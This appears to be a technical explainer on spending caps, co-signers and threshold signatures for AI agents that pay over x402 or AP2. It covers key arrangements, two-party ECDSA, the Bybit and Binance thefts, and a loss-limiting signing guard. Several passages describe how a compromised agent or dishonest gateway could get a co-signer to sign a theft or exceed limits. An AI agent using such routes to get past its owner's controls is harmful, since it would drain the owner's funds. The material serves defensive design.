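# Spending limits and co-signing controls for AI agents that pay through untrusted intermediaries

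## How an AI agent pays through a gateway

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step of a task and ordinary software carries it out. Some agents also buy data, computing time, access to web pages and sometimes physical goods. They spend the money of a person or organisation, called the owner. An agent usually hands the payment to a gateway, which is any service that relays the payment, submits it to a payment network or helps to sign it. The owner usually neither runs the gateway nor can inspect it.

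Owners therefore want restrictions that hold even if the gateway is dishonest or the agent has gone wrong. Common ones are a required signature from a second party (a co-signer), a key that can stop a payment, and a spending cap. Owners have good reason to care whether these work because, as Gong (2026) points out in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, the legal principal remains a human or an institution even when software takes the action.

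### Keys, signatures and accounts

Many agent payments move on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers keep synchronized. Spending from an account there requires a private key, a long secret number. Software combines the key with a message to produce a digital signature. Anyone can then use a matching public key to check that the signature came from that private key and that the message has not changed since. A valid signature does not prove that the signer understood the message or wanted its effects, which is a serious gap for an agent that acts on text from strangers.

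The survey *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) contrasts blockchain transactions with ordinary calls to web services. A bad call to a weather service yields a wrong forecast, but a bad transaction can cause a permanent loss because nobody can reverse a settled payment. Web services also issue narrowly scoped credentials that they can revoke, whereas anyone who holds a private key can do everything that key authorizes.

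The agent usually pays in a stablecoin, a digital token whose issuer aims to keep it worth one dollar. The most important one here is USDC, issued by Circle. A program on the blockchain, called the token contract, records how many tokens each owner has and transfers them when it receives a valid instruction.

In the simplest kind of account, anyone who holds the single private key can spend everything. In a smart account, a program controls spending and can require two signatures, reject payees that are not on a list, or cap the amount. ERC-4337 is the best-known standard for such accounts on Ethereum and related blockchains. Algithami describes standards of this kind as separating the authority to make a transaction from the possession of a key.

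### One purchase over x402

x402 is a protocol for paying over the web. Its name comes from status code 402, "Payment Required", which web servers can return in place of a page. Coinbase, the cryptocurrency company, contributed the protocol, and in July 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced the launch of an x402 Foundation with 40 members to look after it. The current version is 2, which the Agentic AI Foundation's *402 Payment Required* dates to December 2025. In x402 the gateway has its own name, the facilitator. A purchase runs like this:

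1. The owner funds an account with USDC and gives the agent's software the use of a key. The agent needs no account with the seller, only a wallet, as Cloudflare explains.
2. The agent decides to buy and requests the page. The server answers with status 402 and a quote: the price, the token, the blockchain, the payee's address and a time limit. In the worked example in x402's version 2 specification, the price is 10,000 of USDC's smallest units, or one cent, and the time limit is 60 seconds.
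3. The agent's software builds a payment from six fields: payer, payee, amount, the time from which the payment is valid, the time at which it expires, and a nonce. The nonce is a random number that the token contract accepts only once from that payer, so nobody can cash the same payment twice. In the example the payment stays valid for 65 seconds.
4. The software signs these fields with the private key. No money has moved yet.
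5. The agent repeats its request with the signed payment attached. The server can check the payment itself or send it to the facilitator, which tests the signature, the payer's balance, the amount, the validity period and the match with the quote, and then simulates the transfer.
6. If the checks pass, the server does the work that the agent is paying for. Only then does it ask the facilitator to settle. The facilitator submits the payment to the blockchain and waits for confirmation.
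7. The server returns the page together with a record of the settlement. If settlement fails, it returns another 402 with an error.

x402's *Facilitator* page gives the order of the last steps, which leaves some risk on both sides. A server can do the work before settlement fails. It can also collect the money and return something worthless.

As the same page states, the facilitator does not hold funds, but it does hold the signed payment. This is a bearer authorization, meaning that anyone who obtains it can submit it, but they cannot change its payee or amount without forging a signature. The facilitator also pays the blockchain's transaction fee, so the agent does not need to keep a second currency for it. This arrangement covers USDC and other tokens with the same transfer function. For other tokens, x402 uses a contract named Permit2, which first needs a one-time approval on the blockchain.

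These payments are very small. *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) sampled USDC payments of this type on Base, Coinbase's blockchain, between May and November 2026. Of the payments it could decode, it traced 97.8% to registered x402 facilitators. The median payment was $0.0055, and 99% were below one dollar. At the median size, an agent with $100 a day to spend could make about 18,000 payments a day, or one every five seconds. No person can approve purchases at that rate, so software has to enforce the owner's limits.

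x402 does not supply that software. Its specification puts client-side budget management out of scope.

### Mandates in AP2

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) addresses how to prove what the owner agreed to. It is based on the mandate, a signed statement of what the agent may buy, from whom, for how much and until when. The current version, 0.2, added support for purchases that an agent completes while the owner is away. Google released it while donating the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards.

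AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* specification defines two kinds of mandate. The checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers the money and goes to the companies that handle it, mainly the credential provider (which holds the owner's payment methods) and the merchant's payment processor. Each kind comes in an open form, which sets conditions, and a closed form, which approves a specific purchase. Descriptions of earlier versions use the terms "intent mandate" and "cart mandate".

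Suppose the owner wants a certain pair of shoes once the price drops below $100. The agent drafts open mandates with those conditions. A trusted surface, a screen run by ordinary code with no language model, shows the mandates to the owner, confirms the owner's identity and signs them. The open mandates also name the agent's public key, so that only this agent can use them. When the price drops days later, the merchant signs a description of the cart, and the agent signs closed mandates for that cart with its own key. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the credential provider then compares the payment mandates with each other before it releases a payment token, and the merchant does the same with the checkout mandates. According to the payments vendor Eco, the conditions can include a budget, an amount range, permitted payees, permitted payment instruments, a range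 of dates and rules for repeat purchases.

The AP2 specification treats any participant that communicates through a language model as a potential attacker and requires deterministic code to do all the checking. But its rule against double purchases relies on the shopping agent, which must not present another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one. Because the agent might not comply, a merchant or credential provider that wants protection from double use has to keep its own record of the mandates it has accepted.

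### Who checks the limits

AP2 can sit on top of card payments or of x402, and the choice decides who enforces the mandate.

When an agent pays by card, the issuer, which is the bank or company behind the card, enforces the spending limits. It can create a restricted card number for the agent and check the merchant, amount and expiry date before any money moves. But PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that merchants, issuers and card networks do not routinely exchange what the consumer authorized an agent to do. An issuer today can therefore block a payment to the wrong merchant more easily than a payment for the wrong product. EMVCo, the technical body behind chip-card standards, has released a draft framework to help with this problem.

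A plain blockchain account with one key has no issuer. The token contract checks the signature and the signed fields, then moves the money. You et al. write that any condition outside those fields depends on whoever holds the signature, whether that is the agent's software, the merchant's server, a service in between or the facilitator. They use the term "authority gap" for the difference between what the mandate allows and what the signature allows.

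In the shoe example, the signed payment contains an address, an amount and a validity period, but nothing that identifies the shoes or shows that the address belongs to the shop. It also can't enforce a daily limit, because none of its six fields describes earlier payments. The token contract would treat each of a hundred signed $50 payments as valid. A limit on the total has to be enforced elsewhere, either by a smart account's program or by a co-signer that keeps a running total.

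### A running example and the parties that may fail

Suppose a small research firm has an agent that buys market data and computing time. The firm keeps $5,000 of USDC in a smart account and allows the agent to spend $100 a day. The account has three keys. The agent's key sits on the server where the agent runs, because the agent needs it all day. A separate company, the co-signer, holds another key and applies the firm's rules before it signs. The recovery key stays offline in the firm's safe. A gateway sends the payments to the blockchain but holds none of the keys. When the firm sets up the account, it decides which combinations of keys can move the money. A thief who controls the agent needs fifty days to empty the account if the $100 limit works, but may need only one payment if it fails.

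Other parties can also cause problems. Gong describes a chain of delegation in which the agent relies on a model provider, data providers and a wallet operator. Some agents also use a relay, a service that forwards their requests to one of several models. The model provider and the relay hold no keys and are easy to overlook, but both handle the text that specifies what the agent's software should pay.

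| Party | What it sees | What it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The task, the quotes, its own key and every payment it signs | Payee, amount and number of payments, up to whatever its key can authorize |
| Model provider or relay | The agent's requests and the model's answers, including proposed payments | The answer on which the agent acts, for example the payee's address, before anyone signs |
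| Gateway | The quote and the signed payment | Whether and when it submits the payment, and what it reports back |
| Co-signer | The payment requests that reach it, and its own record of past ones | Whether it signs, including for payments that break the rules |
| Merchant | The order, the payer's address and the signed payment | The price and address in the quote, and whether it delivers |
| Owner's device | The approval screen, and any owner's key it stores | What the owner reads before approving, and possibly the limits themselves |

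The gateway's row looks mild because an x402 payment is complete and signed before the gateway receives it. A gateway that helps to sign has more power, since it can influence what the other signers receive. The security analysis by You et al. relies on a similar assumption earlier in the chain, that the component which turns a mandate into a signed message is honest. If that component is the agent, even a perfect signature check provides very little protection.

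### Four kinds of harm

Theft means that money reaches a payee the owner never agreed to. A gateway cannot redirect an ordinary x402 payment this way, because changing the address invalidates the signature. A thief has to act before the payment is signed, by stealing a key or showing the signer a false address.

An agent can overspend even when every payee is legitimate and every payment is valid, because the damage comes from the total. For example, an agent stuck in a loop could buy the same one-cent page 10,000 times and use up the research firm's daily allowance without anyone attacking it. A co-signer that checks each payment in isolation would approve all 10,000.

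Signatures and spending limits protect least against payment without delivery, in which the right merchant receives the right amount but the data never arrives or turns out to be useless. A daily limit only caps the loss. In x402, the transfer does not depend on what the server sends back, and the analysis by You and colleagues does not cover delivery. AP2 produces signed receipts that the owner can use as evidence in a dispute, which helps where someone can order a refund.

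The last harm is a blocked payment. A facilitator can decline to submit, and a co-signer can refuse or simply be offline. For an agent trying to buy concert tickets the moment they go on sale, a one-minute delay may be as bad as a refusal. Protecting against the other three harms can make this one more likely, because every additional signature an account requires protects against theft but adds a party who can block a payment by not responding. The research firm has a recovery key partly so that the $5,000 does not get stuck if the co-signer goes out of business.

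## Which combinations of keys can move the money

The research firm's account has three keys, and the firm has to decide which groups of them can spend the $5,000. A qualified set is a group of keys whose signatures are enough to make a payment, and a signing arrangement is a list of qualified sets. The list can leave out any set that contains a smaller qualified set, because an extra signature never makes a payment invalid. For example, if the agent and the co-signer can pay together, they can also pay with the recovery key added.

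*Asynchronous Authentication* (Mouallem and Eyal, 2023) represents the list of key combinations that can move the money as a monotone Boolean function. The function takes a yes or no for each key, depending on whether a given person has it, and returns yes if that person can pay. "Monotone" means that gaining a key never turns a yes into a no.

### Safety, availability and the veto

Suppose a thief controls some of the keys, either by stealing them or by corrupting their holders. Suppose also that the other holders are honest and refuse to sign a transaction that would steal the money, and that nobody can forge a signature.

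The money is safe exactly when the corrupted group contains no qualified set. A thief who controls a qualified set has every signature the account requires. Otherwise, every qualified set includes at least one honest holder, whose signature the thief cannot obtain or forge.

If some key holders are corrupted, the others can continue making payments if and only if they include a qualified set, which is a group that can sign without anyone else. Otherwise, every qualified set includes at least one corrupted holder, so the corrupted holders can stop all payments by not answering.

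The second fact also determines who can block payments alone. A key's holder can veto payments by refusing to sign exactly when the key belongs to every qualified set, since the holders of any qualified set that omits the key can pay without it. If the co-signer has a veto, the money freezes when the co-signer loses its key, and no fixed list of qualified sets can avoid that.

Many wallets use a threshold, where any j of k keys are enough to move the money. According to *Custody Protocols Using Bitcoin Vaults* (2020), such a wallet withstands the loss of k−j keys and the leak of j−1 keys. Mouallem and Eyal distinguish a leaked key, which both the owner and the thief have, from a stolen one, which only the thief has. A two-of-three account survives one lost key and one leaked key at the same time. One lost key and one stolen key freeze it, because the owner and the thief then have only one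 key each.

Mouallem and Eyal prove that an arrangement works exactly when the owner's keys include a combination that can move the money and the thief's keys do not. They also prove that no arrangement beats a different one in every situation, apart from the useless ones that accept everybody or nobody. Allowing one more combination helps an owner who has only those keys left, but it also helps a thief who has only those keys. If two keys each have an independent 10% chance of being lost and no chance of leaking, an account that accepts either key works 99% of the time, and one that requires both works 81% of the time. If the 10% is instead the chance of a leak, with no chance of loss, the two figures swap. The firm therefore has to judge which failures are likely before it can choose which combinations to allow.

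### Five arrangements for the same account

The gateway holds no key in the running example. The table includes two rows where it holds one, because some services that relay payments also offer to co-sign them.

| Arrangement | Smallest qualified sets | Who can steal | Who has a veto by refusal | Which single lost key the account survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | Agent | Agent | Agent | None |
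| Agent and gateway, both required | Agent + gateway | The two together | Each of them | None |
| Agent and co-signer, both required | Agent + co-signer | The two together | Each of them | None |
| Any two of agent, gateway and co-signer | Agent + gateway; agent + co-signer; gateway + co-signer | Any two together | Nobody | Any one |
| Co-signer plus either agent or recovery key | Agent + co-signer; recovery key + co-signer | Co-signer with either of the others | Co-signer | Agent's key or recovery key |

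Requiring the gateway's key stops a thief who has only the agent's key, provided the gateway refuses the thief's payments. But the firm has to assume the gateway may be dishonest, and a gateway whose key is required could freeze the whole $5,000. Requiring the co-signer's key instead gives the co-signer the same power to refuse a thief or freeze the money, but the firm chose this company to apply its rules and can hold it to a contract.

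"Any two of three" involves the most parties and still works if any one key is lost, but it gives nobody a veto. A limit that one signer enforces covers every payment only if that signer has a veto. The co-signer enforces the $100 daily limit, so the agent and the gateway can exceed it by signing without the co-signer. The gateway and the co-signer can even empty the account without the agent.

The last arrangement meets this condition. Every payment needs the co-signer, and if the agent's server burns down, the firm can take the recovery key out of the safe and move the money to a new account with the co-signer's help. The recovery key does not help if the co-signer goes out of business, though guarding against that was one of the reasons the firm wanted it.

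### How a recovery key removes a veto

The obvious fix, letting the agent and the recovery key pay together, creates another two-of-three account. Any two of the agent, co-signer and recovery keys can then move the money, so the co-signer has no veto. A thief who has taken over the agent and steals the recovery key from the safe, or an employee with access to both, can spend past the daily limit.

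The firm may not notice the change, because the recovery key stays in the safe and every payment in the account's history still carries the co-signer's signature, as it would if the co-signer had a veto. The difference shows only in the list of qualified sets. That list also has to include every set of keys that can change it. If an administrator's key can replace the account's program or add a signer, that key is a qualified set by itself, because its holder can rewrite the rules and then pay.

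As one repair, the account could accept the agent and recovery keys together, but only after 30 days without a payment. While the co-signer works, the agent's purchases keep resetting the clock. If the co-signer disappears, payments stop, and the firm can recover its money a month later. A thief with both keys would have to keep the agent from buying anything for 30 days, and a firm that depends on its market data would notice much sooner. The design suits a busy account better than one that may lie idle for a month. In a variant, the clock starts when somebody announces a recovery, and the co-signer can cancel it.

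*Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin* (Ray and Saraswathi, 2025) gives an economic argument for such delays. Let V be the money in the account, p the chance that the owner can gather enough keys, and q the chance that a thief can. The expected loss in the paper's model is V(1−p) + Vpq/2. The first term is the loss from lock-out, and the second is the loss from theft, assuming owner and thief have even odds of getting the money when both can sign. Raising the threshold lowers both p and q. Owners lose keys over the years, so the best policy in the model usually starts with a high threshold and lowers it after a time lock.

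The result reverses, and the later threshold should be higher, when frequent use exposes the keys and the thief's chances grow much faster than the owner's chances fall. This exception matters for an agent because its key may sign thousands of payments a day on a machine connected to the internet, while the recovery key sits unused. The model cannot represent that difference because it includes only the number of keys, not which ones they are. The difference is still a good reason not to let the agent's key alone authorize payments through the delayed path.

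Ethereum IPTF, which publishes design patterns for institutions that use Ethereum, recommends either a time lock or a pre-signed transaction so that a firm can withdraw its money if its custodian refuses to co-sign. With a pre-signed transaction, the custodian signs a transfer to the firm's own reserve address on the first day, and the firm stores it. A thief who found it could only send the money to the firm. But the custodian has to sign a new one whenever the firm changes that address.

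### Enforcing the list

With on-chain multisignature, the blockchain records the public keys and the threshold. Each holder signs the payment separately, and the computers that maintain the blockchain check that enough valid signatures are present. The holders don't have to compute anything together and can sign hours apart.

A smart account's program can enforce key combinations that a simple threshold cannot express, such as "co-signer plus either agent or recovery key". It can also change which combinations are allowed depending on the payment. The firm could let the agent pay up to ten cents alone, require the co-signer above that, and keep the 30-day timer on the recovery path. Gong recommends putting hard constraints such as caps and approved payees as close to the wallet as possible, but warns that on-chain controls can be rigid, expensive and too public for an institution's policies.

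A threshold signature enforces the co-signing rule through the mathematics of signing instead of on the chain. Each holder has a share of one private key. *DAO to (Anonymous) DAO Transactions* (2026) explains that the private key equals a weighted sum of the shares in any qualified set, while a group below the threshold cannot sign. The holders never compute that sum. They run a protocol that produces the same kind of signature a single key holder would, so the method works even with an account that accepts only one signature. A signature alone cannot enforce a 30-day clock or a daily limit, so the holders' software has to apply those rules before it takes part in signing.

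### Two-party signing, step by step

The simplest threshold signature has two holders, and both must take part. *Fast Secure Two-Party ECDSA Signing* (Lindell, 2017) describes a protocol for ECDSA, the signature method that Bitcoin and Ethereum accounts have traditionally used. ECDSA relies on a public point G on an elliptic curve. It is easy to multiply G by a secret number, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the number from the result.

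In the version below, the co-signer finishes the signature. The first three steps happen once, when the firm opens the account, and the rest happen for each payment.

1. The co-signer picks a secret number x₁ and the agent picks x₂. The private key is their product, x = x₁x₂, which neither of them ever computes.
2. They exchange x₁G and x₂G, each with a proof that the sender knows the secret number. The co-signer locks in its value before it sees the agent's, so that neither can steer the outcome. Both can now compute the public key, x₁x₂G.
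3. The co-signer encrypts x₁ and sends the result to the agent, with a proof that it contains the right number. The encryption method, called Paillier, lets the agent add to the hidden number and multiply it without being able to read it.
4. For a payment, the two pick fresh random numbers k₁ and k₂ and exchange k₁G and k₂G in the same way. Both compute k₁k₂G and derive a number r from its first coordinate.
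5. The agent condenses the payment into a number m. Working on the encrypted x₁, it computes an encryption of (m + r·x₁x₂)/k₂, adds random noise that will cancel out later, and sends it to the co-signer.
6. The co-signer decrypts this and divides by k₁. The result is s = (m + r·x)/k, where k = k₁k₂. This is the standard ECDSA formula, and the pair (r, s) is an ordinary signature.
7. The co-signer checks the signature against the public key and the payment it agreed to. If the agent slipped in a different payment at step 5, the check fails and the co-signer discards the result.

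The real arithmetic uses remainders after division by a very large prime, but small numbers show why it works. Let x₁ = 3, x₂ = 5, k₁ = 2, k₂ = 7, r = 4 and m = 10. The agent's part is (10 + 4·15)/7 = 10, and the co-signer divides it by k₁ to get 10/2 = 5. Someone who held the whole key, x₁x₂ = 15, and used k = k₁k₂ = 14 would also get (10 + 4·15)/14 = 5.

The division by k makes ECDSA hard to share. Computing Schnorr signatures, a related method, only requires adding the secrets and multiplying them by a public number, so each party can compute its own part and the two can add the results.

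Whoever performs the last step controls when the payment can be used. In the version above, the agent never sees a signature that the co-signer has not checked, but the co-signer can withhold the finished signature or submit it late. If the roles are swapped, the co-signer gives its approval at step 5, and the agent then holds a complete payment that it can use at any time within the validity period.

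### Cost, privacy and a record of who signed

Lindell measured about 37 milliseconds per signature between two ordinary cloud machines, each using one processor core, and about 2.5 seconds for setup. Even at these 2017 speeds, the computation is negligible for an agent that pays every five seconds. Operating the service costs more than the computation. Ethereum IPTF lists several network rounds per signature, as well as distributed infrastructure and monitoring that cost more than a single hardware module for storing keys. On-chain multisignature needs less coordination but takes up more of the blockchain, which has to carry and check every signature. The extra fee is trivial for a $5,000 transfer but could exceed the price of a half-cent purchase.

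Multisignature can also reveal how a firm runs its finances. *BlockSci* (2017), which introduced a tool for analysing blockchains, describes how Bitcoin's multisignature exposed the number of keys, the threshold and any later changes. From a change, an observer could infer that somebody had lost a device or an employee had left. Ray and Saraswathi explain that Bitcoin's 2021 Taproot upgrade reduced the problem by putting the spending conditions in a tree and showing only its root on the blockchain. A threshold signature reveals none of this, since it looks the same as one made with a single key.

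The same privacy makes a theft harder to investigate. Boneh and Komlo distinguish accountable threshold signatures, which identify everyone who signed and prevent one group from framing another, from private ones, which hide the signers. Threshold ECDSA is private. If money leaves a two-of-three account that uses it, the blockchain does not show which two holders signed, so the firm has to rely on logs that the culprits may control. The firm also cannot use the blockchain to confirm its list of qualified sets, because the list depends on who received shares at the start and whether anyone kept a copy.

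Threshold signatures have an advantage over multisignature accounts when one holder's secret leaks. The holders can replace their shares of the key without changing the public key, which makes the stolen share useless. *Fast Two-party Threshold ECDSA with Proactive Security* (Koziel, Gordon and Gentry) adds this protection to an improved version of Lindell's protocol. In a multisignature account, a leaked key remains dangerous until the owner replaces it, as Porechna (2026) points out in *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures*.

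### If someone can forge signatures

The safety proof assumed that nobody can forge a signature. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but the companies named no algorithms and saw no immediate threat to the public. A thief who could forge the co-signer's signature would in effect hold the co-signer's key. A thief who could forge ECDSA signatures in general would defeat every arrangement in the table, because adding more keys of the same type does not help.

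The firm would then have to move to a new signature method, and how it enforces its controls would affect how hard that is. Porechna explains that an account with programmable checks can register new public keys one signer at a time. Threshold signing is harder to move because the two main families of quantum-resistant signatures don't yet have practical threshold protocols. The known protocols for hash-based signatures are too inefficient for practical custody, and those for lattice-based signatures are still at the research stage.

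Porechna's own design checks who approved a payment separately from whether enough people did. Each holder signs with an ordinary key of any type and contributes a share of a one-time secret. The account's program uses the shares to reconstruct a code tied to that payment. A thief therefore needs both the signing keys and the shares, which the holders can store separately. The design works only where a program controls the money, so it cannot protect an account that checks only a single signature.

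### Catena's arrangement

Catena, which builds banking services for AI agents, published a demonstration of shared control in February 2026. According to Catena's *What Agents Need Before They Handle Real Money*, the three signers are the customer (through a passkey on a personal device), the customer's agent, and a treasury agent that Catena operates. A payment needs two of two signers or two of three, depending on the configuration.

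In the two-of-three version, the customer and the agent can pay without Catena, and the company presents this as a permanent exit path. The customer's agent and Catena's agent can also pay without the customer, and Catena uses this pair for routine transfers. The customer's veto therefore comes from an additional rule rather than the threshold. By default, this rule requires the passkey for sensitive operations such as withdrawals. In the demonstration, a $10 transfer to the treasury agent went through automatically because a rule allowed up to $50 a day to known treasury addresses. An $8 payment towards a Visa bill waited for the customer's approval. A $25 withdrawal did not go through because the customer rejected it.

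Catena enforces approvals differently from the three methods above. It uses Turnkey, a company that keeps keys in enclaves, which are isolated parts of a processor. According to AWS, whose hardware Turnkey uses, the enclave generates a single secret from which all of a wallet's keys derive. The "signers" approve requests, and software in the enclave counts their approvals before it signs with the one key. Catena writes that neither it nor Turnkey can tamper with the enclave after deployment, but this depends on how well the enclave protects its code and keys.

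The visible rules do not list every qualified set. Turnkey (2025) describes a "root quorum", a group of users whose joint approval bypasses every policy. According to the company's current documentation, Turnkey checks for this quorum before applying any rule that would deny a payment. The customer's veto over withdrawals therefore holds only if the root quorum cannot form without the customer. Catena does not name the root users in its post. The exit path also removes the dependence on Catena but not on Turnkey, whose enclave still has to sign. Authorized users can remove that dependence by exporting the wallet, but anyone who holds the exported key can then move the money alone.

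Small errors in the rules can also change which combinations of keys can move the money. Turnkey's architecture paper gives "approvers.count() > 2" as a rule that any two users can satisfy. Read as ordinary code, it requires three. If a customer with only two approvers copied it, every payment that depended on the rule would be blocked. Catena describes its own system as "not a finished product". A firm should work out these combinations from the rules as written and then test them, including with payments that should fail.

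### What a valid co-signature does not prove

Suppose the research firm's agent asks to pay $40 to a data seller on the approved list. The day's total is still under $100, so the co-signer signs. The firm may already own that dataset, the price may be three times the usual one, or the file may arrive empty. The signature would still be valid, because it proves only that the co-signer's key signed this payment.

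In *ChainIT Transaction Truth*, a white paper from a company that sells payment controls, Tacl, Koepp and colleagues (2026) point out that a company's approval rule can be entirely separate from its signing threshold. Two officers may have to approve a transfer while the machines that sign it follow a different threshold, and the officers may hold no key shares. If those machines sign whatever they receive, the approval rule doesn't protect the money.

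Even a co-signer that inspects each payment can miss what its signature permits. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tests 2,130 generated objects of the kinds that wallets sign, running programs to see which transfers each one allows. In 265 cases, the object allowed a transfer outside the buyer's mandate even though it had passed a check of its fields and expiry date and a check against a list of approved addresses.

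The safety proof assumes an honest co-signer, meaning one that refuses to sign a theft. A co-signer that cannot recognize a theft does not meet that condition, even if it is not malicious. If it signs everything the agent sends, a thief who controls the agent can empty the account, even though the firm's list requires two keys.

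## What a co-signer must check before signing

A dishonest gateway can easily fool a co-signer that learns about payments only from the gateway. Suppose a thief controls both the research firm's agent and the gateway that carries its requests to the co-signer. The gateway sends the co-signer the description "$40 to the approved data seller", along with a 32-byte number to sign. The number is a digest, a fingerprint computed from the complete payment, and nobody can read the payee or amount from it. The description complies with the firm's rules, so the co-signer signs the digest. But the digest belongs to a $5,000 payment to the thief, who already has the agent's signature and now has the co-signer's too.

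Better protection for the co-signer's key would not have helped. Syed, Khan and Akrama point out in *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (2026) that a key in protected hardware can still sign an attacker's message if it arrives through a permitted interface, and that an attacker may control a service with valid credentials. The co-signer therefore has to find out for itself what the firm wants and what the payment does.

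### The checks in order

1. The co-signer obtains the owner's instruction by a path that the gateway does not control. For a single withdrawal, the owner can sign a statement of the payee, amount, asset and network and send it directly. A login code is not enough, because it does not refer to any particular payment.
2. It takes the complete payment, not a digest or a summary, and decodes the exact bytes.
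3. It compares the payee, amount, asset, network and any side effects with the instruction.
4. It refuses to sign if it finds anything unknown or ambiguous.
5. It computes the digest itself from the bytes it has checked, and signs only that digest. If anyone changes a byte, the checks start again.

For frequent small purchases, the research firm can give the co-signer a standing instruction, such as a list of payee addresses and the $100 daily limit. The firm has to be careful where it gets the addresses, because the gateway could have changed any address in a quote that passed through it.

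An x402 payment is easy to decode. The agent signs six fields and a header that identifies the token contract and the blockchain. The co-signer must check the header as well as the fields, because the same number of units could be worth far more in another token.

For a Bitcoin payment, a co-signer must check more than the recipient and the amount. The payment spends whole amounts received earlier and returns the remainder to the payer as change. A thief could leave a $40 payment to the right seller untouched and redirect $960 of change, so the signer must check that the change goes back to the payer. Any money the payment does not assign to an address becomes a fee, so the signer must also look up how much went in. *Release-Bound Withdrawal Authorization for Bitcoin Custody* (Cui, Zhu and Tang, 2026) reports tests of a signer that makes these checks. It signed all 40 legitimate transactions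 and rejected all 128 altered requests, which were of 16 kinds, including substituted recipients, swapped amounts with the same total, and unregistered change addresses. When the researchers signed seven of the altered transactions without the checks, Bitcoin's own software accepted all seven.

Some transactions move no money but give someone the power to move it later. They might add a signer, let a contract withdraw tokens, or replace the program that controls a smart account. A co-signer that checks only amounts would treat these as harmless payments of zero. Syed and colleagues would therefore bar the credentials used for routine payments from approving any such change.

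### The Bybit theft

In February 2025, attackers stole more than $1.4 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, which kept the money in a multisignature wallet. Syed and colleagues describe how the attackers compromised a developer's machine at the company that provided the wallet and inserted malicious code into its interface. Bybit's signers saw what looked like a routine transfer, but they approved a call that replaced the wallet's program with one the attackers controlled.

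The attackers altered the signing interface so that it showed a transfer when the bytes to be signed would change the wallet's program. They did not break the cryptography or need to steal the signers' keys. Extra signers do not help against this attack if they all rely on the same altered interface. A signer who decoded the bytes with separate software would have found the program change and could have refused to sign.

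### The Binance withdrawals

On 29 October 2026, an attacker moved about $6.3 billion in digital assets out of Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published within hours, reported no evidence that any wallet's private key had leaked. The company suspected that the attacker had used an engineer's compromised laptop to reach a service container, an isolated environment for running software, and had submitted withdrawals from there. In an initial report on 3 November, Binance (2026) wrote that the attacker had used an internal signing service to start transactions outside the normal withdrawal process. If so, the attacker did not need to steal a key, because the signing service had access to the keys and produced the signatures.

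Many of the transactions were plain transfers. Five wallets sent 233 million XRP, a digital currency, to the attacker within four minutes. On Ethereum, the attacker used regular transfers against some addresses. Against at least one other, the attacker used EIP-7702, a feature that lets an ordinary account delegate control to a program (Tomlin, 2026, *How the Binance hack happened on-chain on Ethereum*).

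The delegations made the theft harder to stop. Binance suspended withdrawals, but the delegations were already on the blockchain and worked without Binance's systems. The wallet used a form of threshold signing, so the team had no single private key to revoke them quickly and had to develop a special procedure. The last unauthorized transfer went through at 23:56 UTC, almost four hours after the first, and Binance cleared the delegation at 00:10.

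Binance most recently put the affected assets at about $6.34 billion, of which it reports about $2.85 billion as frozen or intercepted. EconoTimes' *Binance Probes Wider Breach After Estimated $6.3 Billion Theft* (2026) gives a similar estimate from the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs, which traced $6.36 billion across ten blockchains. The FBI holds North Korea responsible.

Binance says that its investigation is ongoing, that the frozen amount still has to be reconciled, and that some technical details are confidential. *Binance taps Google's Mandiant, others for security audit after $6.3bn breach* (Bulusu, 2026) reported on 24 November that the exchange had hired the security firms Mandiant, SlowMist and Verichains to review its procedures. Cui and colleagues note that the public account does not describe the signing system in enough detail to show that any particular protocol would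 have prevented the theft. The account supports the general point that protecting keys is not enough, but it does not specify which checks the signing service made.

### Why trades are harder to check than transfers

The bytes of an ordinary USDC transfer fix its result, so the payee receives either the stated amount or nothing. When an agent trades on a blockchain, it often trades with a pool, a program that holds two tokens and sets the price from their quantities. The bytes of such a trade specify what the agent sells, but what it receives depends on the pool when the trade executes.

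For example, a pool might hold 100 ether and 250,000 USDC and keep the product of the two amounts constant. Ignoring fees, an agent that sells it 25,000 USDC should receive about 9.1 ether. Before the trade executes, another trader buys ether from the pool with 50,000 USDC, which raises the price, so the agent receives only 6.4 ether. The other trader then sells the ether back and makes about $7,900. This is called a sandwich attack, and it doesn't change the bytes the agent signed. The order could have prevented it by setting a minimum amount of ether to accept, but a compromised agent can set that minimum to zero.

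*Proof-Gated Signing* (Ghosh, 2026) uses the term "state drift" for the difference between the state when a transaction is checked and the state when it executes. Drift can occur, for example, when the owner of a contract replaces its program or the issuer of a token raises the fee it takes from each transfer. A co-signer can therefore approve a transaction that causes a loss even after decoding it correctly and simulating it.

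### How Proof-Gated Signing limits the loss

Proof-Gated Signing (PGS) puts a guard between the agent and the signing key. The agent proposes a transaction, and the guard simulates it on a copy of the blockchain to see what it would do to the wallet. If the transaction meets the guard's rules, the guard signs it together with conditions that the wallet's program will check during execution.

The main rule limits how much value a transaction can lose. Let L be the value that leaves the wallet minus the value that enters it, not counting payments to approved payees. Let V be the total value that leaves, again without those payments. Let W be the loss already counted in the current session. The guard requires

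L ≤ sV + f and W + L ≤ W_max.

In Ghosh's tests, s is 3%, f is $25, and the session budget W_max is $5,000. An agent that sells $10,000 of USDC for $9,850 of ether loses $150, which is below its limit of $325 (3% of $10,000, plus $25). If the ether were worth $9,600, the loss would be $400 and the guard would reject the trade. A $40 payment to an approved payee counts as no loss.

PGS also has four structural rules:

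- Money sent to ordinary accounts, meaning those that a key controls instead of a program, goes only to approved payees and stays within a cap for each.
- No untrusted party has permission to withdraw tokens after the transaction.
- Contracts that the wallet owns keep the same owner.
- No tokens without a known price enter or leave the wallet.

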